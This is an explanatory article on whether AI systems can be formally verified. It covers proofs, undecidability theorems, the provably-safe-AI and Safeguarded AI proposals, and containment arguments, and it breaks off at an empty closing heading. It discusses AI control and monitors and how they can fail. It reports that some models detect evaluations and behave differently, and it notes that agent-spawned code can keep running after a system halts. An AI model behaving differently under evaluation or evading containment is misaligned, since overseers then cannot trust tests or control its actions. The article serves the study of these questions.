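# Whether AI behaviour can be exhaustively analysed on real computing hardware

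## What exhaustive analysis of an AI system would have to cover

Exhaustive analysis of a machine establishes what it does for every input in every state it can reach, not only in the cases someone has tested. This is routine for simple machines. A coin-operated turnstile has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push, so a table with four rows describes everything it can do. AI systems run on digital chips, but nobody has such a table for any large one. These systems consist mostly of neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers. A training procedure sets those numbers, and no engineer chose any of them for a purpose. Whether people can establish what such a system will and will not do matters wherever failure could do serious damage, as in aircraft, medical devices or software agents with access to a company's files.

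The main tool for exhaustive analysis is formal verification, which means proving that a mathematical description of a system has a stated property. The method works well enough on conventional software for commercial use. Amazon Science's *How to integrate formal proofs into software development* describes a project in which one full-time verification engineer and two interns, working with the developers, verified 171 entry points of a widely used code library, "with some assumptions". Those assumptions matter because the proof is about the description, while the actual system runs on a physical machine. Everything that physically carries out a computation, from chips and memory to the low-level software that drives them, is called the substrate.

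### From numbers to text

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a stack of layers. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, writes a layer as f(A·x + b). Each unit, or neuron, multiplies every input number in x by a weight from the table A, adds up the products, adds a constant from b, and applies the nonlinear function f to the result. A common choice for f is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Each layer's output is the next layer's input. In an image classifier, the first list holds the brightness of the pixels and the last holds one score per category, and the highest score decides the label.

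A language model runs the network in a loop, which *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives in a few lines of pseudocode. Software first splits the text into tokens, mostly fragments of words, from a fixed vocabulary. The network takes the tokens so far and returns a probability p for each possible next token. The program then draws one token at random, with chances proportional to p^(1/τ), appends it to the text and runs the network again. When τ, the temperature, is 1, the probabilities stay the same, and as τ approaches zero, the program almost always draws the most likely token. The network's last step gives every token a probability above zero, so in exact mathematics any text is possible unless the surrounding software discards unlikely tokens before the draw. A proof that a language model "never" writes something therefore has to rely on that software. Without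 it, one can only prove a statement about probability.

### Specifications, verifiers and certificates

A specification is the exact statement of the property to prove. It usually has two parts, a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. *When to Trust AI* (2023), a survey of verification methods for neural networks, gives the general form for a network f:

for every x, if x satisfies the precondition, then f(x) satisfies the postcondition.

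Nobody can write a mathematical specification of which arrays of pixels show a dog, and Bollig remarks that anyone who could would probably not need a neural network for the task. People can specify that a small change to a picture, with "small" given as a number, leaves the label unchanged, or that two loan applicants who differ only in gender get the same decision. The properties that can be proved are therefore often substitutes for the one people care about.

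A verifier is an algorithm that takes a network and a specification and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". In the standard terms, used by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) in *No Soundness in the Real World*, a verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares true every property that is true. Either is easy to achieve alone, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "true" is complete. Szász and colleagues point out that a search for failures that returns "true" whenever it finds none is also complete, because a property that holds has no failures to find. Testing works this way, so it is complete but not sound.

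Many sound verifiers work with bounds, which are proved limits on a quantity such as an output or a probability of failure. A bound need not equal the exact value. Suppose a specification requires a braking signal above 0.5 for a whole range of camera images. A verifier that proves the signal lies between 0.7 and 0.9 has shown that the specification holds, without computing the signal for any single image. But if the true range is 0.6 to 0.8 and the verifier can only prove limits of 0.3 and 0.9, it must return "unknown" even though the specification holds. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of networks, says such methods are incomplete because their bounds are loose.

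A certificate is finite, machine-checkable evidence that a property holds, such as a proof written in a formal language. It is different from certification, which is an authority's formal acceptance that a system is fit for a stated use.

### The layers between a proof and an event

Suppose a company runs a language model as an agent on its computers, and someone proves that the agent never deletes a file outside one project folder. The files outside that folder are safe only if many other things are true besides the theorem.

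The analyst assumes that the machine loads the same weights the proof uses, and that nobody trains the network further. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, treat verification as work done once, as long as the model stays the same. The analysis must also cover arithmetic, because most proofs concern a theoretical network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds its results. Dijkstra, in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), held that a proof should list the properties of arithmetic it relies on, which he said he had learned from his own blunder. He had helped implement a programming language in which two numbers counted as equal if they differed only in the last digit, so programmers could no longer conclude from a = b and b = c that a = c.

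The analyst assumes that the numerical libraries, compiler and operating system between the arithmetic on paper and the chip carry out the operations in the proof, in an order the proof allows, and keep other programs from overwriting the network's memory. Szász and colleagues combine number format, operation order, software optimisations and hardware into a single variable and define the deployed network as a function of that variable, so the same weights can compute a different function on another machine. The analyst also assumes that the chip's circuits implement the documented instructions and that the physical device behaves as its digital design specifies.

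The network only produces text, which another program turns into a command. If the folder contains a link to a directory elsewhere, and the specification treats the link as part of the folder while the operating system follows it to that directory, the agent can delete the wrong file even if the network has no fault. Dolcetti and colleagues give the example of the Model Context Protocol, an interface that connects AI applications to outside tools and data. It joins components of very different kinds, each of which may need its own method of verification, and it opens new points of attack. The analysis must also cover the environment, which includes the users, web pages and other programs that supply the inputs. The analyst assumes that these inputs meet the precondition and that the specification describes the harm people fear. A specification that only forbids deleting files, for example,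 would still allow an agent to overwrite every file with blanks.

The trusted base of a proof consists of the parts and assumptions that must be right for the proof to hold of the real system. According to Amazon Science's *A gentle introduction to automated reasoning*, automated proof usually covers just one layer, most often the source code, whereas a test also exercises the compiler, the libraries and the processor. Engineers who have a proof covering every input to one layer therefore still run tests, even though each test checks only one input.

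### Four strengths of claim

People who ask whether anyone can know what an AI system will do may want different things. The most demanding is a prediction of every output. In one sense, a language model's weights and program already determine the probability of each continuation of each prompt, but there is no known way to find these probabilities without running the network on each prompt.

Proving that one property holds for all inputs is weaker than analysing a system's behaviour exhaustively. For example, a proof that an agent never deletes a file outside its folder does not show what the agent will write or whether it will do its job well.

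A bound on a probability is weaker still. *When to Trust AI* uses the term quantitative verification for computing the proportion of inputs that satisfy the postcondition. This proportion depends on how often each input occurs. A fault that affects one prompt in a billion matters little if prompts arrive at random but a great deal if an attacker is looking for it.

The weakest claim is that no failure appeared in tests. Dijkstra wrote that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show ...". Test results can bound the probability of failure only if the tests are independent draws from the same inputs that the system will meet in use. Then 3,000 trials without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand, since a system that failed at that rate would pass all 3,000 only about one time in twenty (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). AI systems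 put this condition in doubt in a way that older machines did not. The International AI Safety Report found that some models can tell an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly (reported in AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

### Why testing every input stops early

Testing every possible input amounts to proof, and this is feasible when the inputs are very small. A function of one 32-bit number has 2^32 possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, which take about four seconds to test at a billion tests a second. The source code of the programming language Rust includes such a test, which takes about an hour to run through every 32-bit floating-point number. According to a comment beside it, the same test is infeasible for any larger format.

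Testing every input is already impractical for two 32-bit numbers. Amazon Science's introduction describes a loop written to check that x + y equals y + x for every such pair, which was abandoned after 48 hours. At 430 million checks a second, the loop would have needed more than 1,360 years. Two 64-bit numbers have 2^128 combinations, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Testing them all at 10^18 tests a second would take about 10^13 years, several hundred times the age of the universe.

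With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 different prompts of 1,000 tokens, a length of a page or two. That number is finite, but it is far too large to test them all. Faster hardware barely helps, because each added token multiplies the number of prompts by 100,000. A computer a million times as fast could cover prompts only about one token longer in the same time.

Dijkstra considered a much simpler device, a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 products would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones would come up. He argued that a tester who treats the circuit as a black box can only sample its behaviour, so a convincing demonstration that it works correctly has to use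 its internal structure.

### Proof without enumeration

School algebra settles at once what the loop could not: x + y equals y + x for all numbers, provided that the compiler and the processor work. The same kind of argument can cover a neural network. Bollig gives a network with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output, which computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂ = max(x₁, x₂).

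The first step holds because ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) equals x₂, whether x₂ is positive or negative. One line therefore proves that the network returns the larger of its two inputs for infinitely many pairs of real numbers.

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Bollig keeps the network's shape but changes the weights to values such as 0.33 and 1.13, and notes that it is now less clear what the network computes. The inputs 3 and 2 give 3.049, and 4 and 9 give 9.026, so the network seems to return roughly the larger input. A short calculation proves this for the square where both inputs are between 0 and 1. One neuron is always active there, and the other two switch on or off along straight lines, one of which is the diagonal x₁ = x₂. These lines cut the square into three triangles. Inside each triangle, the gap between the output and the larger input is a linear function, so its largest and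 smallest values occur at the corners. The triangles have five distinct corners, and calculating the gap at each one shows that the output exceeds the larger input by at least 0.062 and at most 0.149 everywhere in the square.

Five evaluations have bounded the network's output on infinitely many inputs, without anyone having to work out what the individual weights do. Practical verifiers extend this idea. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes methods that run a network on an infinite set of inputs at once. However, the number of pieces can grow very quickly as neurons are added, and opinions differ on how far any such method can scale.

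Some researchers hold that proofs can bound what an AI system does even when nobody can predict its outputs. Others hold that complete analysis of such systems is impossible, no matter what methods are used or how fast the computers are. A third group expects assurance to stay partial, with proofs for some components and properties, and tests, monitoring and judgement for the rest.

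## The case that proofs can bound systems nobody can predict

A proof can be very hard to find and still be easy to check. In a formal language, a proof is a list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a checking program only has to work down the list. Finding a proof is much harder because the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length. *Provably safe systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, bases an argument for controlling advanced AI on this difference. It cites a checker for the proof language Metamath that is 300 lines long and takes time proportional to the length of the proof.

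The checker tests a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it or why. Even an AI that is far more intelligent than its users, or hostile to them, cannot get a false theorem past a correct checker. Its users can therefore treat the AI as a black box and act only on proposals that come with a proof. They need to understand the checker and the statement proved, but not the AI or the proof itself, which may be far too long for anyone to read.

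In his 1998 thesis, George Necula proposed attaching proofs to programs, which he called proof-carrying code. His original applications were modest, such as type safety, which rules out errors like treating text as a number. Tegmark and Omohundro want to require such proofs for any AI system that could do serious harm. They divide the work into four steps: discovering an algorithm, specifying what the code must satisfy, writing the code and proving that it meets the specification. People would keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make it complete, and AI would do most of the rest.

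Tegmark and Omohundro think language models are too messy inside to verify easily, so the program that finally runs would generally not be a neural network. A network would learn a skill, and an AI would then turn what the network had learned into ordinary code, either by writing the code directly or by extracting it through mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network compute. They think networks are better than other programs at learning but have no special advantage once training is over. This approach avoids having to verify a huge network, but only for skills that someone manages to convert. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI able to write out all its own knowledge as code might need to be at least as intelligent as a human, and by then the method could come too late.

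### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, turned the idea into a general design with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence that the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification in the world model. The design works with any kind of AI, including one that nobody can interpret.

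The world model lets a proof cover more than the AI's own output. Without one, a verifier can show that a car's braking signal stays above 0.5, but not that the car stops before the wall. The model does not have to predict everything exactly. For human behaviour, for example, it can allow a set of possible actions, and the verifier must then show that the specification holds for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that modelling the world may often be easier than understanding the AI, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

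They grade each part by how much safety it would give if it worked. The table shows some of the levels.

| Part | Bottom of the scale | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data (0) | Causal models that human experts have fully audited (3) | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law (4), or a property proved for every possible world (5) |
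| Specification (0–7) | None (0) | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3) | Everything humans might want, in every context (7) |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee (0) | Automated search for failures, guided by the system's internal states (5) | A sound bound on the probability of failure (9), with a proof short enough for people to read and check (10) |

Ordinary testing of AI systems, including automated attacks on them, falls between levels 1 and 5 of the verifier scale. At level 6, the search would also cover every input if it ran forever, but that is little use to someone who has to decide this year. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that strong guarantees start at level 8, where the tester can use a formula to calculate how much remains uncovered after a finite time.

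The guarantee is quantitative and always relative to the world model. It can be a proof that the specification holds for all inputs, or a proved upper limit on the probability of violating it. Where neither is possible, the definition allows an estimate of that limit which converges as computing time increases.

Specifications get harder to write as the task gets broader. Keeping a drone inside a safe region is routine work for control engineers. Dalrymple and colleagues give a harder example, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. They suggest that the safety of a whole system can be easier to define than the correctness of its parts. For example, engineers can specify that a self-driving car keeps its distance from solid objects, even though nobody can specify exactly what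 its camera software should recognise as a pedestrian.

### A controller for a pressure tank

Suppose a chemical plant has a tank that is safe up to 10 bar, and an AI proposes a new program for the valve that lets gas in. The program saves energy, but it consists of thousands of rules that no engineer at the plant can follow. The engineers write the specification, which is that the pressure never exceeds 10 bar. They also write a world model:

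- The tank starts empty, and the program receives a pressure reading every second that is within 0.1 bar of the true pressure.
- The pressure rises by at most 0.2 bar a second while the valve is even partly open, and does not rise while it is shut.
- The valve is fully shut within two seconds of a command to close and stays shut until a command to open.

The AI has to prove only one fact about its program, which is that the program commands the valve to close at every reading of 9 bar or more. Simple arithmetic does the rest. Take any moment and go back to the last reading below 9 bar. The true pressure at that reading was below 9.1 bar. The next reading came at most a second later and produced a command to close, and the valve was shut within two more seconds. The pressure therefore rose for three seconds at most, and stayed below

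9.1 + 3 × 0.2 = 9.7 bar.

The proof holds whatever the program does at readings below 9 bar, so it does not depend on most of the program's thousands of rules. The engineers still cannot predict when the valve will open, but they know the pressure stays below the limit.

The engineers run the checker on the plant's own computer, giving it the program, the model, the specification and the proof. If the checker accepts the proof, they can install the program without trusting the AI or the company that made it. Otherwise, they keep the old controller.

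The proof guarantees that the real tank is safe only if the model is accurate. If the sensor sticks at 8 bar, the program may hold the valve open until the tank bursts, even though the theorem is true of the model. A worn valve that takes five seconds to shut raises the bound to 10.3 bar, and a stronger pump that adds 0.5 bar a second raises it to 10.6. A fire next to the tank would increase the pressure even with the valve shut, which is impossible in the model. The proof also covers only the program as written, so the compiler must translate it correctly and the chip must run it correctly and on time.

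Dalrymple and colleagues show in a simple case how to include such doubts in the guarantee. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For the tank, with one step a second and an ε of one in a billion, this lower bound is about 97 per cent over a year and 73 per cent over ten years. The engineers would have to get the figure of one in a billion from data on sensors, valves and fires, because it cannot come from the proof.

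Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor to check the world model while the system runs and to hand control to a simpler backup if the model fails. At the plant, a rise of more than 0.4 bar between successive readings would contradict the model, and the monitor could respond by opening a relief valve. But this test would miss a stuck sensor. Tegmark and Omohundro propose using several sensors and comparing their readings.

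An economy or a crowd is much harder to model than a tank, and critics doubt that anyone can model either well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

### Choosing a program that can be proved safe

An obvious objection comes from a theorem Alan Turing proved in 1936. In its modern form, it states that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program will eventually halt. Similar results rule out a general method for sorting all programs into safe and unsafe ones.

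The reply is that builders don't have to verify every possible program. Someone could write a valve controller that runs another program to completion before closing the valve. The valve would then close only if that program halts, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program halts. But the plant's operators can instead require a controller with a proof that it will close the valve. Turing's theorem does not rule out such proofs for particular programs.

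Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, distinguish whether a program is safe from whether a proof of its safety exists. As with Dijkstra's tests, one successful attack shows that a program is unsafe, but no list of failed attacks shows that it is safe. A single proof is enough to show that a proof of safety exists, and a machine can check it in a finite number of steps. Kang and Kim also show that better AI does not remove Turing's limit. If no algorithm can correctly sort the programs into safe and unsafe, any automatic search that declares a program safe after a computable number of failed attacks will be wrong about infinitely many unsafe programs, however clever its guesses. A more capable AI can still find proofs for more of the programs that have them.

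Builders can also accept only programs from a restricted class for which the question is decidable, which means some algorithm always answers it correctly in finite time. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) gives a simple case. If every program halts within a number of steps that can be worked out from its text, running a program for that long reveals whether it takes a forbidden action in that run. The restriction has to limit what the programs can compute, so requiring a standard format does not make the question decidable if programs in that format can still compute everything they could before.

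But a strict gate also rejects some safe programs. The theorem in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) means that adding rules can never eliminate these rejections. For a tank, this matters little because a simple rule at 9 bar is enough. For an AI meant to do general office work, nobody may be able to find proofs for most of the useful programs. The reply to Turing works in principle, but its practical value depends on how many useful programs have proofs that people or AI systems can find.

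Tegmark and Omohundro argue that society should accept this burden, even if it is heavy. Gödel's completeness theorem states that whatever is true in all models of a theory has a proof. They infer from this, and from the finite number of states in real computers, that a safety property without a proof must have some violation, which a sufficiently capable attacker may find. Their inference shows that a safe finite system has a proof of its safety, but not that the proof is short enough for anyone to write down, so a system may be safe even though no one will ever be able to prove it.

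### From programs to physical devices

Tegmark and Omohundro also describe "provably compliant hardware", which would run only code that carries a proof of meeting the required specification. A graphics processor would not run an uncertified AI program, and a DNA synthesis machine would not fill an order that lacked a proof of safety. They also suggest chips that work only in permitted locations, stop after a set date, or need a steady supply of digital tokens. A regulator could shut down AI systems running on chips that need tokens by withholding them.

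Such devices need protection from people who can open them up. Tegmark and Omohundro want sensors for temperature, electromagnetic fields, pressure and other signs of tampering, with proofs that the sensors detect every physically possible attack. A device that detected an intrusion would erase its cryptographic keys, though they note that an attacker could exploit this defence to disable equipment. They also describe a known attack in which someone hides a capacitor in a chip's circuits. A rarely used instruction slowly charges the capacitor, which gives the attacker access to the system once it is full. They argue that provably protected manufacturing could prevent this, but they also want chips designed so that inspectors can find such flaws.

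Dalrymple and colleagues include the same plan in their framework because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of hardware. In their most ambitious version, engineers would derive the world model from the laws of physics and prove each simplification sound. They expect this to take an immense amount of computation.

Much of this was still a research agenda when Tegmark and Omohundro wrote. They list a usable mathematical framework for provably compliant hardware among the unsolved problems. The framework would have to limit the error that arises when engineers describe a physical device as a computation.

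### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest practical effort discussed here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original plan for a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a given application, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials. ARIA wanted guarantees comparable to those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

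The programme had three strands. The first would build the languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs. The second would give £18 million to one non-profit to develop the machine learning. The third would try the method in practice, and involved nine research teams across the UK, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

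ARIA cancelled the £18 million grant in 2025, close to the October deadline for applications. Dalrymple explained the decision in an interview published that November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). General AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities without a dedicated team to develop them. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have chosen none of the applicants. He suggested that a first demonstration could be a formally verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure.

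Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new direction in a May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. The thesis moves the £18 million into tools that let large numbers of AI agents write models, code and proofs. Ammann also gives a political reason for the change. The original programme was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers, but timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI whether or not governments agree.

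ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications. Its *Safeguarded AI* programme page states that AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper was supposed to offer a much safer way to use powerful AI than a general chat interface, but it protects people less if anyone can get the same AI without it. The first-round projects continue to their planned end, and Ammann still hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

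Cybersecurity became the new priority partly because software is easier to specify than the physical world. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), in a £20 million call for proposals, limits its claim to attacks that send data to a system to make its code behave in unintended ways. If a proof shows that the code can only behave as intended, these attacks fail. ARIA excludes phishing, wrong settings, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, and estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cybercrime. By October 2026 it was funding eight projects, with targets ranging from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

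ARIA did not attribute the change to a failed proof or to a finding that the gatekeeper design was impossible. But the change postponed the most informative test of the original idea, which was to run AI in physical systems under quantitative guarantees. Success in cybersecurity would show that AI can help prove large programs correct, but it would be much weaker evidence that anyone can model a power grid or a hospital well enough to make a proof useful.

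The new programme tests the assumptions behind its proofs. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check. ARIA therefore planned to have an independent team attack each verified system. Each cycle lasts eight weeks, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one week to attack it, and one week to review the results and choose the next target. The attackers can see the whole development and verification process. If a proof is valid, they can succeed only where the specification or the list of threats is incomplete, or where a part of the system that the proof relies on fails in practice.

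## The case that complete analysis is impossible

Some researchers think that no method could ever establish everything an advanced AI system will do. Most rely on theorems about computation, such as the one Turing proved in 1936. Others argue from physics that people, their surroundings or the machines themselves are too complex to model. The theorems are proven, but researchers dispute whether they apply to the systems that people build.

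### The halting problem

Some programs eventually finish, or halt, and others run forever. The halting problem is to find one method that can take any program with any input and always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether the program will halt. Running the program is not enough, because a program that is still running after a year may stop the next day or never.

To see why no such method exists, suppose that someone has written one as a program called H. The text of a program is just a string of symbols, so a program can take another program's text as its input, or even its own. A programmer could therefore use H to write a program D, which takes the text of any program P and works in two steps:

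1. D runs H to find out whether P halts when its input is P's own text.
2. If H returns "halts", D enters an endless loop. If H returns "does not halt", D stops.

Now the programmer runs D on D's own text. If H returns "halts", D loops forever, so H is wrong. If H returns "does not halt", D stops, so H is wrong. H has to return one of these answers, and both are wrong, so no program can do what H was supposed to do.

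The proof assumes nothing about how H works, so it covers methods nobody has invented yet, including any AI that runs as a program.

### From halting to harm

In 1953, Henry Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about what programs do. Suppose a detector could tell, for any program, whether some input makes it print the letter X. For any program M that prints nothing and any input w, we could write a new program that ignores its own input, runs M on w and then prints X. The new program prints X exactly when M halts on w. The detector would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

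Rice's theorem rules out a general test for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. "Behaviour" here means the outputs a program gives for its inputs. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that questions about a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states, fall outside the theorem and are easy to settle.

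Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the same construction to AI that might harm people. They call a superintelligence containable if a control program can block it whenever it would do harm and let it run otherwise. The control program needs a harm checker that can determine whether running any given program on a given input would harm anyone. To show that no such checker exists, they describe a program that first carries out an arbitrary computation and then harms people. The computation itself has no effect on the outside world, so the program does harm if and only if the computation halts. A general harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem. If the computation searched for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture, the checker would have to settle the conjecture.

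Alfonseca and colleagues extend the proven result about arbitrary programs to a superintelligence by assuming that the machine can simulate any computation, takes the state of the world as its input, and is written in a language with at least one command that harms people. They conclude that containment is incomputable. But a machine that can carry out any computation need not harm people when a computation finishes, and it may never use the harmful command. The result rules out a single control program that works for all such machines, without showing that any particular machine is beyond control.

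Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment strictly, requiring the control program to let every harmless program run. A control program that blocked whatever it could not prove harmless would err only by blocking harmless programs. They doubt that this would be much use. They point out that formal verification works only for restricted programs and inputs, as in train scheduling, and think that nobody could solve problems like epidemics and poverty within such limits. That judgement about which AI systems would be useful does not follow from the theorem.

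### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita asks whether a safety guarantee can survive when an AI changes its own program. In the paper, a safety property is a set of behaviours that count as safe. An update rule is an algorithm that turns any program into its next version, and the new version's behaviour must depend only on the old version's behaviour. The main theorem covers any rule that makes at least one safe program unsafe and does not make a program safe if it never returns anything. For such a rule, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. This follows from Rice's theorem, because whether a program keeps its status depends only on its behaviour.

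Gumbau Mezquita infers that even if a program is known to be safe, no algorithm can tell whether its next version will be, so only systems that have stopped changing can have lasting guarantees. This does not follow from the theorem. In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it returns an answer for every input, and the update rule removes its answers for all inputs except 0. Every new version is therefore unsafe, so if a program is known to be safe, an algorithm can always correctly answer that its next version will not be. The undecidable question in this example is whether the current program is safe.

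Some other update rules make the question undecidable. For example, a rule could produce a new version that first runs a computation specified by the old one and returns answers only if that computation halts. But builders can choose the rule, and they can require a proof for each new version before it runs. Gumbau Mezquita recognises this option but notes that the system has to wait during each check and give up safe changes whose proofs are too complex.

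The paper also argues that a second AI could not solve the problem by supervising the first. A weaker supervisor would miss some of the first AI's behaviour, and an equally capable one would be just as hard to verify. The proof for weak supervisors assumes they judge a system only by its outputs on a finite list of inputs. An AI could then behave well on those inputs and badly on all others. This is a serious problem for testing, but a supervisor that reads the program or checks a proof about it is not limited to those inputs.

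Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to finite hardware with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. It implies that no algorithm can decide, for every logical statement, whether the statement holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that, for any one fixed structure, exhaustive search can decide whether a statement holds, although the search may take impractically long.

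### Safety, trust and general intelligence

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, consider an AI that does the checking itself. Their theorem depends on three definitions:

- An AI system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

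There is a proof that no AI system can be safe, trusted and able to solve every problem that people can. Here, a safe system never makes a false claim, and to trust a system is to assume it is safe. In the simplest case, an AI called A judges whether programs finish, and always gives the same answer for the same program. Someone writes a program G that runs A on G's own text. If A returns "G always finishes", G loops forever, and otherwise G stops. If A is safe, it cannot return "G always finishes", because G would then loop forever and the claim would be false. A must therefore return something else, which makes G stop. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning to prove that G finishes, but A cannot give that answer, so there is a problem that people can solve and A cannot.

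Engineers could build a new version of A that handles G, but someone could then write a similar program about the new version. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that give probabilities and only have to be right to within 0.25. They prove that for any such system that always finishes, there is a program that halts with a probability of at least 0.99 but on which the system always abstains.

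The theorem defines "safe" as making no false claims, so an AI that makes only true claims counts as safe even if it does serious damage. The definition of AGI is also demanding, because one unsolved problem disqualifies a system that outperforms people at almost everything else. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that looser definitions may be compatible with one another. The theorem limits what an AI can establish about programs that refer to it, and is not evidence that people cannot analyse the AI. In fact, the human proof about G depends on an assumption about A's behaviour on every input.

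### What the theorems leave open

Rice's theorem, like Turing's, still allows proofs about particular programs. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this when they define the halting problem. They also discuss busy beavers, which are very simple abstract computers that write as many symbols as possible before they halt. No algorithm can identify these machines for every number of internal states. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, about 40 five-state machines remained that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration settled all the five-state machines with a computer-checked proof. Undecidability means that the methods must become more complex without limit as the number of states grows, but it does not make any particular number of states unsolvable.

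Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements about individual programs unproved. For example, a program can go through all the system's proofs and stop if it finds one that 1 = 0. Because the system is consistent, the program never halts, but the system cannot prove this. The theorem would be a practical obstacle if useful AI systems were among these programs, but nobody has shown that they are.

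An agent that runs code supplied by its users comes closer to the programs in these theorems. Whether it ever sends a certain email may depend on whether a user's code halts, and no general method can determine that. But it can still be possible to prove that the agent won't send the email whether or not the code halts, for example by showing that it has no access to an email account. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that sufficiently powerful AI will be unpredictable. Even if such an AI is unpredictable, it may still be possible to prove limits on some of its effects.

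### Machines that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the theorems and propose building only AI systems that are certain to halt. An ordinary neural network always halts, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic in each of a fixed number of layers. A language model runs its network in a loop and might never produce the token that ends the text, so the surrounding software stops it after a set number of steps. Agents add more loops around the model. Melo and colleagues therefore want a counter, or some other built-in mechanism, that forces the whole system into a final state it cannot leave. They suggest a limit of around 2^80 steps and about 32 final states, few enough for specialists to study each one.

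They claim that once a system is certain to halt, its other properties become decidable too, including whether it does what people want. This is true only if its inputs are also limited. For any program M, we can write another that receives a number n, runs M for n steps, and does harm if M has stopped by then. The new program halts for every n, but it does harm for some n if and only if M halts. Since no general method can decide whether M halts, none can decide whether programs of this kind are harmless.

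If every input has a fixed length of L bits, a checker can try all 2^L of them. Melo and colleagues call the problem "decidable, though intractable" in this case.

Even with a time limit and a single input, for some programs a general checker can do hardly any better than run the program until the time is up. Panigrahy and Sharan prove this with a program that runs a checker on itself and stops if the checker returns "does not halt within T steps". If the checker returned that answer quickly, the program would stop within T steps and the answer would be wrong. A checker that is never wrong must therefore run for almost T steps or return "don't know".

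Melo and colleagues also propose a filter that avoids checking every input in advance. A second program, the judge, examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a standard output it accepts, so the combined system can release only accepted outputs, whatever the network computes. Melo and colleagues concede that defining the judge is the main difficulty, and that halting does not make a system aligned with what people want. A judge that examines one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up. For example, it might accept a hundred bank transfers of £900 each but reject one of £90,000. Halting also does not undo what a system has already done, and code that an agent has started on another computer may continue to run.

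### Arguments from physical complexity

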